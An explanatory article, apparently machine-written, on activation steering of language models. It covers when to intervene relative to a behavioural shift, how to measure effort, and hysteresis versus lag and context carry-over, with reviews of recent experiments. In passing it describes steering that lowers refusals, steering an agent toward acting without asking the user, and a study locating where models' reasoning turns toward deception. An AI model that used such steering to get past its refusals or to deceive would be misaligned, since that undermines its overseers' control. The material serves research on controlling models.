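# Timing and hysteresis in steering language models at run time

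## How a running model is steered, and what counts as before, at and after

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers usually shape its behaviour by training it in advance or by writing instructions into its prompt. In activation steering, an engineer instead changes the numbers that pass between the model's layers while it runs, so that the output becomes, for example, politer or less likely to contain a refusal. The model's weights stay the same, and the engineer can start the change, stop it or flip its sign at any word. This raises the questions of whether steering works better before a behaviour sets in, as it sets in or once it is under way, and whether reversing a change in behaviour takes more effort than preventing it.

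### From the prompt to the next word

Language models work on tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so everything the model has produced becomes part of its input.

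Inside the network, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Small models have 12 layers and large ones have 96 or more, according to an earlier draft of the textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total for one token is its residual stream, and people who work on steering usually use "activation" to mean the value of that total at a given layer.

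Only one component, attention, moves information from one token to another, and it moves it forwards only. From each token's activation a layer computes a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the layer compares its query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of each token up to and including itself, and takes a weighted average of the values $v_j$:

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

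where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. A token's key settles how much weight it gets, and its value settles what it contributes.

Later tokens cannot alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software computes these once and stores them. *Stream2LLM* (2026) describes the two stages of a run in terms of this store. In prompt processing (prefill), the model handles all the prompt's tokens in parallel and fills the store. In generation, it produces one token per step, each time drawing on the whole store and adding one entry. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) points out that prompt processing also produces the first token of the response. A change to the last prompt token can therefore affect that first token, while a change that starts only with the generated tokens comes too late to do so.

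### Adding a vector

Most steering is addition:

$$\text{new activation} = \text{old activation} + \text{strength} \times \text{steering vector}$$

To build a steering vector, an engineer usually collects one set of texts that show the behaviour and another set that lack it, runs both through the model, and records the activations at a chosen layer. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the vector as the average activation on the first set minus the average on the second. The steering strength is a single number, and a negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour.

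A single pair of texts can be enough to build a steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love", and used the resulting vector to turn an insulting continuation of "I hate you because" into a declaration of love. That method adds the vector only at the start of the user's prompt. A later and very common method, contrastive activation addition, averages over many pairs and, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, adds the vector at every generated token. Because the two methods differ in both how they build the vector and when they add it, comparing their results would not show which difference mattered.

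How can a push on one token change a word fifty tokens later? Suppose the engineer adds a vector at layer 10 to a single token of the prompt. That token's activation changes from layer 10 upwards, and with it the keys and values that those layers store. Every later token that draws on them picks up some of the change. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe the effect as spreading vertically, through the layers, and horizontally, into later tokens. They warn that a push at every step can compound until the text degrades. (Their own method edits the stored keys and values directly, once, when prompt processing is over.)

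The text is a second route by which steering can have a lasting effect. If steering changes which word the software draws, that word stays in the context, and the model conditions on it from then on. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only a short run of tokens, beginning with the last token of the prompt, and the effect outlasted the steering. Their experiments could not show which of the two routes was responsible.

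Switching the steering off stops the vector from being added to new activations, but the altered keys and values stay in the cache. To remove them, the software has to reprocess the text without the vector, and even then the text still contains any words the model generated while steered.

Decoding-time control either changes the probabilities from which the software draws the next token, or rejects a stretch of text and draws again. It does not edit the activations, and it can influence later words only through the text it keeps.

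### Before, at and after

"Before" and "after" are relative to a behavioural shift, which is a change in the probability of a behaviour large enough to alter the likely outcome. The probability at a given point can be estimated by stopping the model there, having it finish the text so far many times, and counting the share of finished texts that show the behaviour. A change in probability is a better marker than the first word that shows the behaviour, which often comes too late because earlier text may already have made the behaviour nearly certain.

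In an invented example, a student asks a model for an opinion on a weak essay, and the model reasons for four sentences before it replies. The behaviour of interest is undeserved praise.

| Sentence of the model's reasoning | Probability of undeserved praise once the sentence is in place | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The essay argues for closing the city centre to cars. | 0.10 | before |
| 2. All three of its sources come from one newspaper. | 0.15 | before |
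| 3. The student sounds nervous, so criticism can wait. | 0.70 | at |
| 4. I will say that it is ready to hand in. | 0.95 | after |

The shift happens in sentence 3. Steering is "before" if the engineer applies it to the prompt or to sentences 1 and 2, "at" if it acts while the model is producing sentence 3, and "after" if it begins once sentence 3 is complete. At the end of sentence 4, the reply does not yet contain any praise, so a filter that looks for praise would find nothing.

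The change must be large enough to distinguish from sampling noise. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) located points of this kind in models' reasoning about whether to deceive. They drew 50 continuations at each point and counted only changes of more than 0.3. With 50 samples, the standard error of one estimate is at most about 0.07, and that of the difference between two estimates about 0.10, so their threshold is roughly three standard errors. By this standard, the step from 0.10 to 0.15 could easily be chance, but the step from 0.15 to 0.70 could not. The last step, of 0.25, would fall just short of the threshold.

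"Before" and "after" are relative to the shift, which need not happen where prompt processing ends and generation begins. In the essay case, much of generation also comes before the shift. If the student had written "please be kind, I'm exhausted", the probability might have reached 0.90 before the model generated anything. The shift would then fall within the prompt, and all of generation would come after it.

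"At" and "after" also differ physically. Steering during sentence 3 can stop the model from producing that sentence, whereas steering from sentence 4 onwards has to counteract the influence of a sentence already in the context, with its keys and values stored.

### Three measures of effort

Comparing the effort of two interventions requires setting the same target for both, such as a probability of undeserved praise below 0.20. Effort is what it takes to reach that target, and it has three common measures: the strength of the intervention, the number of steered tokens, and the loss of capability, meaning the accuracy or fluency that the model loses on unrelated tasks. These measures can give different results, and such cases are easy to find.

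Strength is the easiest setting to report and probably the most misleading. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, looked for the lowest strength at which most of a model's outputs turned into nonsense. On a small Gemma model it was 3 when they steered every token, 5 when they steered all the tokens of the prompt, and 50 when they steered only the last one. On a Llama 2 model the last figure was 80. So a strength of 10 is enough to turn most outputs into nonsense when every token is steered, but is well below the limit when only the last prompt token is.

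*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested a vector meant to make a model act on its own initiative rather than ask the user. At strength 2, steering all tokens reduced asking by 0.76 standard deviations, and steering only the prompt reduced it by 0.64. Steering only the generated tokens reduced it by 0.20, which was not distinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that whether the model asks or acts is determined during prompt processing. That may be right, but a strength of 2 may simply have been a small dose for the generated tokens. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, steering only the prompt tokens broke the text at a strength of 5, while steering only the generated tokens broke it at 50 on Gemma and 80 on Llama 2. The same strength can therefore have different effects at different stages. The two papers used different models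 and vectors, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

Strength and token count also trade against each other, and for a single attention computation Zhu and Zhu worked out the rate. Take a vector added at strength $\lambda$ to a set of tokens $S$. To imitate this by steering only one token $j$ of that set, use the strength

$$\beta^* = \lambda \, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where the $a$'s are the attention weights from before the intervention. Say the set has 128 tokens and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If all of them carry equal weight, the single token needs a strength of 12.8. If it carries ten times the weight of each of the others, it needs only 1.37. Judged by strength, the one-token version is then about fourteen times the effort; judged by the number of steered tokens, it is a 128th of it. The match is exact only when steering leaves the attention weights unchanged, and it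 takes the rest of the context as fixed, which free generation does not. Zhu and Zhu accordingly don't use the formula to pick strengths for controlling behaviour.

Loss of capability is closest to what a user would care about, but strength doesn't determine it either. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* used the love-minus-hate vector at strength 3 to make text less toxic. It measured disfluency by perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for another model to predict. With the same vector, layer and strength, perplexity rose from 16.0 to 20.4 on one collection of prompts and from 19.3 to 48.0 on posts from the message board /pol/.

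A steering method can also preserve accuracy simply by steering less. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to bring a chosen topic into a model's answers, and compared steering the whole sequence with steering four tokens of the prompt. On Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, accuracy on a short set of school arithmetic problems was 97.0% without steering, 6.6% with whole-sequence steering and 78.2% with four-token steering. Four-token steering also had the higher steering score on those problems (1.04 against 0.75, out of 2). On the much smaller Gemma2-2B, it again preserved more accuracy (50.5% against 10.7%), but its steering score was lower (0.36 against 0.66), so some of the accuracy advantage may have come from steering less.

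One remedy is to limit in advance how much capability the model may lose. For each number of steered tokens, Zhu and Zhu chose the strength that gave the most control while the model kept at least 80% of its unsteered score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This makes interventions of different lengths comparable, although the loss can still differ between them within that limit.

### Two questions, two experiments

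To study timing, an experimenter would change only when they intervene. In the essay case, they would apply the same vector at the same strength to the same number of tokens before, during or after sentence 3, then compare the probabilities of undeserved praise.

The question of reversal is how the amount of steering needed for the same result depends on the starting point. For example, we can compare the steering needed to keep a probability below 0.20 when it starts at 0.10 with the steering needed to bring it below 0.20 when it is already at 0.95.

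Evidence about timing is often not evidence about hysteresis, and vice versa. If steering the prompt works better than steering the response in runs where no shift has yet occurred, that result concerns timing and doesn't show how much steering it takes to reverse a shift. Late steering can also look weak simply because few tokens remain in which it could take effect. And prevention might need weak steering on 200 tokens where reversal needs strong steering on a single token, so which one takes more steering would depend on how it is measured.

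Without a reliable warning, preventing a shift means steering every run, including those in which nothing would have gone wrong. If one run in ten shifts, prevention reduces capability in ten runs for every one in which reversal does. Reversal could therefore take five times the effort in a single run and still take less effort overall. Only the comparison within a single run bears on hysteresis, the dependence of a system's settled state on its history, and even there, greater effort for reversal is not enough to prove hysteresis.

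## What hysteresis means and how it differs from delay and memory

Reversing a shift can take more effort than preventing it for at least three reasons. The system may have two stable states, it may be slow to respond, or its earlier output may still be part of its input. These problems have different remedies, since a slow system needs only time, while a model whose context is full of flattery may need a different context.

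### Two criteria for hysteresis

*The Impact of Multistability on Hysteresis Arising in Linear and Nonlinear Systems* (Faraj Rabbah and Chow, 2020) uses a definition in which a hysteretic system has several stable equilibria and moves between them much faster than its input changes. A stable equilibrium is a state that the system keeps under a constant input and returns to after a small push. Having several stable equilibria is necessary for hysteresis but not sufficient. For example, in the system dx/dt = 0 every value is stable, but no input has any effect.

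They also give a test for hysteresis, which is to vary the input up and down periodically, plot the output against it, and repeat at lower and lower frequencies. The system is hysteretic if the plot still encloses a nonzero area as the frequency approaches zero. A loop at a single frequency is not enough to show hysteresis. *Hysteresis in the Linearized Landau-Lifshitz Equation* (2015), a paper on magnetism, points out that one of the two criteria concerns the system's internal state and the other only its input and output.

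*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of hysteresis. In its model, people who rely on AI lose skill, which makes AI more attractive to them. As the benefit of AI rises slowly, adoption stays low until the benefit reaches 0.925, then jumps. If the benefit falls again, adoption stays high until the benefit drops to 0.325. At 0.6, adoption may be low or high, depending on its previous level, so returning the benefit to an earlier value may not return adoption to its earlier level.

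People also use the term "hysteresis gap" when a user has argued a model out of a correct answer and it is hard to argue the model back, and "path dependence" when earlier training affects what later training can do.

### A system with two stable states

The standard small example, which Faraj Rabbah and Chow also use, is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + u$$

Suppose x near −1 means frank criticism of the student's essay and x near +1 means undeserved praise. The input u is the sum of everything that pushes x towards one or the other.

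Under a constant input, x rests wherever x³ − x = u. With u = 0, the resting points are −1, 0 and +1. A small push away from −1 or +1 dies out, while a small push away from 0 grows, so only −1 and +1 are stable. A resting point is stable if 1 − 3x² is negative, which requires |x| > 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. Putting x = −0.577 into x³ − x gives u = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385, and x = +0.577 gives −0.385. The critical branch therefore ends at u = +0.385 and the praising branch at u = −0.385, and both exist between those values.

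As u rises slowly from zero, the state moves from −1 to −0.79 at u = 0.3 and −0.577 at u = 0.385. Beyond that point no stable equilibrium remains nearby, so the state jumps to about +1.15. Lowering u back to 0.3, or even to zero, does not undo the jump. The state falls back only once u drops below −0.385.

We can compare prevention with reversal by writing the input as u = d − c, where d is a disturbance that pushes towards praise and c is a counter-input. We set d = 0.5.

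- Prevention starts near −1 and has to keep u below 0.385. It needs c > 0.5 − 0.385 = 0.115.
- Reversal starts near +1.19, where the system has settled under the disturbance, and has to bring u below −0.385. It needs c > 0.5 + 0.385 = 0.885.

Reversal therefore takes about 7.7 times as much counter-input. This ratio depends on the disturbance. It is 52 at d = 0.4 and 2.25 at d = 1, so a ratio reported alone mostly reflects how close the disturbance was to the edge. The difference between the two thresholds, which is the width of the loop, stays constant at 0.77.

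The large counter-input is also needed only temporarily. Once x is back on the critical branch, any counter-input above 0.115 keeps it there, even while the disturbance continues.

If the disturbance ends before anyone intervenes, a system that has shifted stays near +1 with no input. Reversing it needs c > 0.385, but only until x drops below zero, after which x falls to −1 on its own. A system that has not shifted needs no intervention, so the ratio is infinite or meaningless.

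These thresholds assume unlimited time. Just past the end of a branch, the state moves very slowly because the forces on it almost cancel. If a counter-input exceeds the reversal threshold by a small amount ε, the crossing takes roughly 2.4/√ε time units. That is about 24 units when ε = 0.01, compared with about half a unit for an ordinary adjustment near +1. A short run can therefore end before the state has crossed, making a sufficient strength look too weak.

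### A system that is merely slow

Compare

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u$$

For any constant input, this system has one resting point, x = u. Faraj Rabbah and Chow prove that a linear system of this form cannot be hysteretic.

Suppose praise counts as undeserved when x exceeds 0.2, and the disturbance is again 0.5. Prevention has to keep the resting point below 0.2, which requires c > 0.3. Reversal starts from x = 0.5 and also requires c > 0.3, so the two differ only in waiting time. With c = 0.4, x never exceeds 0.2 under prevention, while reversal takes 1.4 time units to bring it back down to 0.2.

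With a deadline, this delay looks like a difference in strength. If x has to be below 0.2 within one time unit, reversal needs c > 0.47. Language models stop after a limited number of tokens, so experiments on them nearly always have a deadline.

A slow response also produces loops. If u follows a sine wave of height 1 and angular frequency ω, the slow linear system's plot of x against u is an ellipse with area πω/(1 + ω²). That area is 1.57 at ω = 1, 0.31 at ω = 0.1 and 0.03 at ω = 0.01. For the cubic system, which is hysteretic, the area approaches 1.5 as the sweep slows. The size of one loop therefore can't distinguish the two systems, because the linear system swept quickly produces a slightly larger loop than the cubic system swept slowly.

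### A system whose past stays in its input

*Context carry-over* is the persistence of a behaviour because earlier text that shows it is still in the model's context.

A second invented model of the essay case shows how large this effect alone can be. Suppose the probability that the next sentence contains undeserved praise is 0.35 + 0.6s, where s is the share of earlier sentences that contain it, and that counter-steering subtracts a constant from this probability. The probability without counter-steering is 0.35 after ten sentences with no such praise and 0.95 after ten that all contain it. Lowering it to 0.20 for the next sentence takes a subtraction of 0.15 in the first context and 0.75 in the second, five times as much.

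Yet this model has a single resting point. With a constant subtraction of 0.3, the share drifts towards 0.125 from either context. The drift slows because each new sentence dilutes the old ones less than the last did. Starting from the context full of praise, the probability would take about 1,300 more sentences to drop below 0.20. The shift is therefore permanent for practical purposes, although deleting the ten sentences would end it immediately.

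Carry-over of this kind is well documented. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) placed errors in a model's history on long step-by-step tasks and found that accuracy on later steps fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models were still susceptible, although Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on were not. Errors can carry over even if the model would not have made them itself. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave seven open-weight models wrong answers drawn at random from the options of multiple-choice science questions, and more than 75% of the incorrect answers the models then gave repeated a supplied one. Recognising the error does not always help. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B's performance remained strongly degraded even after it correctly judged the draft in its context to be wrong, while models of the Nemotron family partly recovered.

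When a model acts on files or websites, the effects of its past actions can also persist outside the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varies the record of an action separately from its lasting consequence, and finds that removing an error from the record hurts when its consequence remains.

Carry-over can be an alternative to bistability or a way of producing it, depending partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the text counts as input, the network has no hidden memory of a shift beyond its stored keys and values. If the text counts as part of the state, as in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), generation is a feedback loop and may well have several stable states. In the invented model it has only one, because a rise of one point in the share of praise raises the next probability by only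 0.6 points. Two stable shares would require a range of shares over which the rise in probability exceeded one point. Frigerio and colleagues found the equivalent condition for AI adoption, where the self-reinforcing loss of skill creates two stable states only if it outweighs the forces working against it.

Bistability in the strict sense can occur in a steered language model, at least in an artificial set-up. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, steered a small Qwen model with a vector built from philosophical and neutral sentences. At each step, Jones fed back the probability-weighted average of all the word vectors instead of a drawn word. The average always went in at the same position after the same prompt, so no text accumulated. At one steering strength and one temperature, the loop settled into "is it is it" from one starting state and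 into repeated paragraphs beginning "The existence" from another. Eight scans over strength and temperature found both families of loops at 9,675 of 49,152 settings, about a fifth. At a fixed temperature, the "is it" loop vanished at a definite steering strength, just as the branches of the cubic system end at ±0.385. The slow crossing also appeared, since getting past the place where the loop had been took 14 rounds at 0.0001 from that strength and 144 rounds at 0.000003 from it.

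The result shows that a steered network can have two stable states under the same input. Jones notes that ordinary generation, with sampled words and a growing context, is a different system. The result therefore doesn't show whether politeness, refusal or deception ever behaves this way in a normal conversation.

### A mood with inertia built in

One study has reported hysteresis in a language-model agent outright, and its loop areas are easy to misread. Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model an external mood, consisting of three numbers that a separate program updated after every turn and wrote into the prompt. A word-list sentiment scorer supplied the raw score $\hat a_t$ for each turn. The mood $a_t$ then changed with a velocity $v_t$:

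$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + (1-\mu)(\hat a_t - a_t), \qquad a_{t+1} = a_t + v_{t+1}$$

The inertia μ determines how strongly the previous change carries into the next one. The conversation followed a fixed script of 25 turns, with hostility starting at turn 6 and reconciliation at turn 14. Subaharan ran each condition five times.

| Condition | Loop area | Runs in which the mood became positive again |
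|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0 | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| μ = 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
| μ = 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

The failure to recover that Subaharan reports is a long lag in a conversation too short to show the recovery. Subaharan concludes instead that inertia increases hysteresis and that too much inertia prevents recovery. But the update rule is linear, and for a constant score its only resting point is a mood equal to the score. The equations imply that a deviation from that point shrinks by a factor of √μ per turn as it oscillates. At μ = 0.95, it takes about 27 turns to lose half its size, and the conversation ended after 25.

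The area compares the mood's path over time on the way down with its path on the way up, but it doesn't match the two at equal inputs, so it is not the area of an input-output loop. With μ = 0, the rule copies the previous turn's score. This condition has a one-turn delay and no inertia, yet its area is still 4.36. The areas hardly varied between random seeds, which suggests that the script and the update rule largely determined them.

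None of this counts against the method for its intended purpose, making a chatbot's tone change gradually. But the inertia comes from a program outside the network. Feedback between the mood in the prompt and the model's replies could in principle create two stable moods. Testing this would require keeping the user's input constant until the mood settled, starting once from a good mood and once from a bad one.

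### Four tests

Four manipulations help separate the causes. The table lists what each cause would produce on its own, assuming for the waiting test that any outside disturbance has ended.

| Test | Two stable states | Lag | Context carry-over with one resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep strength up, then down | The loop keeps its width as the sweep slows | The loop shrinks towards nothing | The loop shrinks, but very slowly |
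| Stop steering and wait | The shift stays | The shift fades at a steady rate | The shift fades more and more slowly |
| Counter-steer | Reversal has a higher threshold, however long one waits | The same strength is enough if held | The strength needed falls as new text accumulates |
| Supply the shifted text, with no steering | The shift appears and lasts if the text is past a critical amount | No shift | The shift appears at once, then fades |

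Sweeping the steering strength up and down is awkward in a language model because the result depends on whether the experimenter keeps the generated text between steps. Restarting from the original prompt at every strength removes all trace of earlier steps, so no loop can appear. If the text continues, carry-over contributes to the loop. The useful comparison is between a sweep that keeps the text and one that clears it at each step, with both repeated using more tokens per strength. Random sampling also separates the upward and downward paths, so one pair of curves is weak evidence. *When Regulation Has Memory* (2026), a study of simulated agents, used pairs of runs with the same random seed, computed a signed area for each pair, and reported the mean with a 95% confidence interval. Areas that are positive in some pairs and negative in others then average out.

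Sampling noise complicates waiting because it can push a system out of a stable state. Farid let GPT-2 write at a low temperature, and it fell into two repetition loops, stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens, and left both. In Farid's analysis, each repetition at first makes the next one more likely, but this effect levels off, so the model is certain to escape eventually. The expected wait grows exponentially as the temperature falls. There is no reason to expect an ordinary lag to depend on temperature in this way, so it is worth repeating the test at two or three temperatures.

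For counter-steering, the experimenter has to find the lowest strength that reaches the same target from each starting point with the same number of tokens, and then repeat the search with more tokens. If the gap between these lowest strengths closes, it was due to lag or dilution. If it stays open, it is the best evidence for two stable states, provided that the strengths are well below those that turn the text into nonsense.

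Supplying the text takes the least work of the four tests. The model, now unsteered, continues the text it wrote while steered. The software computes all the keys and values afresh, so only the words carry over. If the behaviour persists as strongly as before, the words are enough to explain it; if it disappears, the altered keys and values were responsible. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, combined a forced opening of this kind with release and counter-steering, and attributed the persistence to the text rather than to bistability.

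Testing with a single supplied text cannot rule out two stable states that the text itself sustains. To check for them, the experimenter has to start runs from texts in which different shares of the sentences show the behaviour, such as a tenth, a half and nine tenths, and let each run continue long enough to settle. If there is one stable state, all the runs drift towards the same share. If there are two, the runs split into two groups, and the starting share at which they split is how far a shift can go before it sustains itself.

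## Steering only the prompt or the first words of a response

Many steering methods add their vector at every generated token. If how a response develops depends mostly on how it begins, nearly all of those additions are unnecessary and may reduce accuracy. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test this by steering only the prompt, only the first tokens of the response, or scattered tokens. Their results partly answer the timing question but provide little evidence about reversal.

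### Stopping after one token

Zhu and Zhu use the name Prefix Steering for steering a fixed number of tokens, starting with the last prompt token. At a length of one, it changes only that token. They compared lengths of one and five with steering throughout the response (full steering), with a written instruction, and with no intervention. They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion.

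| Task | Wanted behaviour | Test of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A refusal or a harmless reply to a harmful request | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) |
| Sentiment | A positive reply to a negative text | Multiple-choice questions |
| Politeness | A polite reply to an impolite text | Multiple-choice questions |
| Boxed answer | A maths solution whose last line gives the answer in a box | Accuracy on the same maths problems |
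| Plain answer | A maths solution whose last line gives the answer in plain text | Accuracy on the same maths problems |

Zhu and Zhu tried nine layers and four strengths on 50 examples, then chose the settings by their rule of retaining at least 80% of the unsteered capability score. The strengths were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, where 1 meant a vector as long as the average activation at that layer. They also ran the comparison with a second method, COAST, which rotates the activation to a set angle from the steering vector without changing the activation's length.

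On the safety task with OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short prefix kept most of the control of full steering and preserved more capability. A longer prefix gave slightly more control but reduced capability further. The other models and tasks mostly followed this pattern, although full steering gave stronger control in some cases. Whether steering worked better than written instructions depended on the task. Instructions did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that these models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use a box matches that tendency and an instruction to omit it has to overcome it.

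The two formatting tasks are the most informative about timing, because steering that ended after one or five tokens still influenced the format of the final answer. That answer appears only at the end of a worked solution, which could run to 4,096 tokens. The judge, a separate language model, accepted only a last line in the right form and ignored matching phrases in the middle of the reasoning. The effect on refusals is easy to explain, because steering the last prompt token made OLMo begin with "Sorry", and a text that begins that way usually goes on to refuse.

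On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also tried schedules that weaken the steering gradually and two that set the strength from the model's current state. One-token steering generally preserved the most capability. Several of the other schedules reached higher control on some tasks, but none consistently improved on the short prefixes in both control and capability. But the exponential schedule decayed slowly. Its strength after $t$ tokens was $e^{-t/128}$ of the starting value, which is still 37% after 128 tokens. Over a 512-token response, that adds up to about 126 tokens at full strength, so the schedule is more like full steering than one-token steering.

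The design may have favoured the short prefix. The steering vectors came from activations at the last prompt token, where Prefix Steering acts, and a vector built from later tokens might have worked better later in the response. The tested strengths were also ten times apart, which probably hurt full steering more because its usable range is narrower. A strength of 0.1 might be too weak and 1 destructive, with nothing tested in between.

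Zhu and Zhu varied how long the steering lasted, but every prefix began at the same point. To test timing itself, they would also have had to steer a single token later in the response, such as fifty or five hundred tokens in. Their results show that brief early steering is often enough, but not that equally brief steering would have less effect if it came later.

### Why one token can stand in for many

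Prefix Steering began with a comparison to prompting. An instruction in the prompt influences the response only through the keys and values of its tokens, which later tokens attend to. Zhu and Zhu asked whether changing an existing token could have the same effect as adding one.

Steering one prompt token can have the same effect as adding an instruction token, for a single attention computation seen from a single later token. Suppose the last prompt token has attention weight 1 and value $v_n$, and an added instruction token would have weight 3 and value $v_p$. Together they would contribute $v_n + 3v_p$ with a total weight of 4. The last prompt token can contribute the same on its own if steering changes its value to $(v_n + 3v_p)/4$ and raises its weight to 4. Moving its activation three quarters of the way towards that of the instruction token gives the right value. Correcting the weight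 requires a further change that alters the token's key but not its value. The proof assumes that such a change exists and that the later token's query responds to it.

The same steering vector then works for a family of later tokens. Each additional instruction token or steered token can add constraints that shrink this family. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch between steering and prompting tended to grow with the number of instruction tokens or steered tokens. Adding one fixed vector at more tokens therefore doesn't necessarily make steering more like an instruction.

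The earlier formula for trading steered tokens against strength follows from similar reasoning. If attention weights stay fixed, adding a vector $r$ to token $i$ at strength $\lambda$ shifts the output by

$$\frac{\lambda\, a_i\, W_V r}{\sum_m a_m}$$

where $W_V$ is the matrix that turns activations into values and the sum runs over the whole context. Adding these shifts over all the steered tokens, and setting the total equal to the shift from token $j$ alone at strength $\beta$, gives the formula. Zhu and Zhu checked the prediction on 100 harmful requests, and of the single-token strengths they tried, the predicted one gave the smallest average mismatch.

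Attention weights rarely stay fixed, though, because steering changes keys as well as values. Steering a token at strength $s$ multiplies its attention weight by $e^{sc}$, where $c$ measures how well the steering vector's key matches the later token's query. In the earlier example, one token steered at strength 12.8 replaces 128 equally weighted tokens steered at 0.1. If $c = 0.1$, steering at 0.1 raises each of the 128 weights by only 1%, but steering at 12.8 multiplies the single token's weight by 3.6. If the 128 tokens are the whole context, steering the single token then shifts the output by about 3.5 times as much as intended. With $c = -0.1$, the token's weight falls, and the shift is only 0.28 times the intended one.

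Even a perfect match would not guarantee the same behaviour. The formula covers one attention computation, but a model runs many in each layer, each with its own weights and so its own matching strength. In free generation, the two runs also diverge as soon as one produces a different word, and only full steering keeps adding the vector to each new token. A perfect match may not be desirable anyway, since an exact imitation of full steering would reproduce its loss of capability.

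### Steering an agent's prompt, its output or both

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* tested steering Qwen 3.5-35B during prompt processing only, during generation only, or during both. The model worked as an agent on 50 scenarios, with tools for running code, searching the web, reading files, writing files and asking the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. One steering vector was meant to increase its autonomy, and the main measure of success was the number of proactive calls, meaning calls to any tool except the one for asking the user.

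The table gives the average number of proactive calls per scenario. The unsteered average was 0.30.

| Steered tokens | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.04 | 1.16 | 0.64 |
| Generation only | 0.42 | 0.32 | – |
| Both | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.92 |

At strength 2, steering both the prompt and generation had an effect of 1.01 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 for the prompt alone and 0.02 for generation alone. At strength 1, steering generation alone had an effect of 0.13 standard deviations. The paper concludes that steering during generation has "zero effect".

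The data support a weaker claim, that prompt steering beat generation steering at this strength. The gap between 1.16 and 0.32 calls is between two and three standard errors, by a rough calculation from the reported spreads. A moderate effect of generation-only steering is still possible. With 50 scenarios per condition, the standard error of the effect is about 0.20, so the 95% interval around 0.02 runs from roughly −0.37 to +0.41. For the number of questions to the user, the interval for generation-only steering reaches −0.59, close to the −0.64 for steering the prompt alone.

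The bottom row of the table fits less well with "zero effect". At strength 2, extending the steering from the prompt to generation raised the average from 1.16 calls to 2.10. At strength 3, it raised the average from 0.64 to 1.92, and the share of scenarios without any tool call fell from 72% to 36%. By the same rough calculation, these gains are about 2.4 and 3.7 standard errors. At strength 1 there was no gain. So steering generation had little effect by itself but a considerable effect when the prompt was steered too. Perhaps it can sustain this behaviour but not start it. The experiment also cannot rule out that the larger total dose made the difference.

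The limits Gao and colleagues found on steering strength show a similar interaction. On Gemma, output steering was harmless alone, but adding it to prompt steering lowered the limit from 5 to 3.

The agent experiment also suggests that a strength of 2 was weak for steering the generated tokens. At a strength of 5, the model made no tool calls in any scenario, whether steering covered the prompt alone or both the prompt and the generated tokens. Generation-only steering was tested only up to a strength of 2, where 38% of scenarios had no tool call, the same share as in the unsteered model. A fairer comparison would have increased its strength until it did as much damage as prompt steering. It is hard to predict the necessary increase from the limits Gao and colleagues found, because their models wrote at most 32 tokens, and a longer output contains more steered tokens and might break down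 sooner.

The generation-only test also covered just one of the paper's five traits. For deference, steering the prompt alone had a slightly larger effect than steering both stages (0.80 against 0.76 standard deviations), but the difference is far too small to interpret. For eagerness to use tools, at strength 3, steering both stages produced 4.00 proactive calls per scenario, while steering the prompt alone produced 1.24. Steering both stages still had the smaller standardised effect (0.39 against 0.56) because the number of calls varied so much between scenarios.

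It is also unclear how far the result extends to other models. Three in four of this model's layers are recurrent, meaning they summarise the text so far in a fixed-size state instead of storing keys and values for every token. The paper proposes that prompt processing writes the decision into that state. If so, the result may not hold for models that rely on attention alone, which the experiment did not test. Each scenario also ran for up to five turns, with tool responses in between. If the software treats those responses as new prompt text, "prompt-only" steering acts again at every turn, so some of it comes quite late.

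### Moving a single steered step

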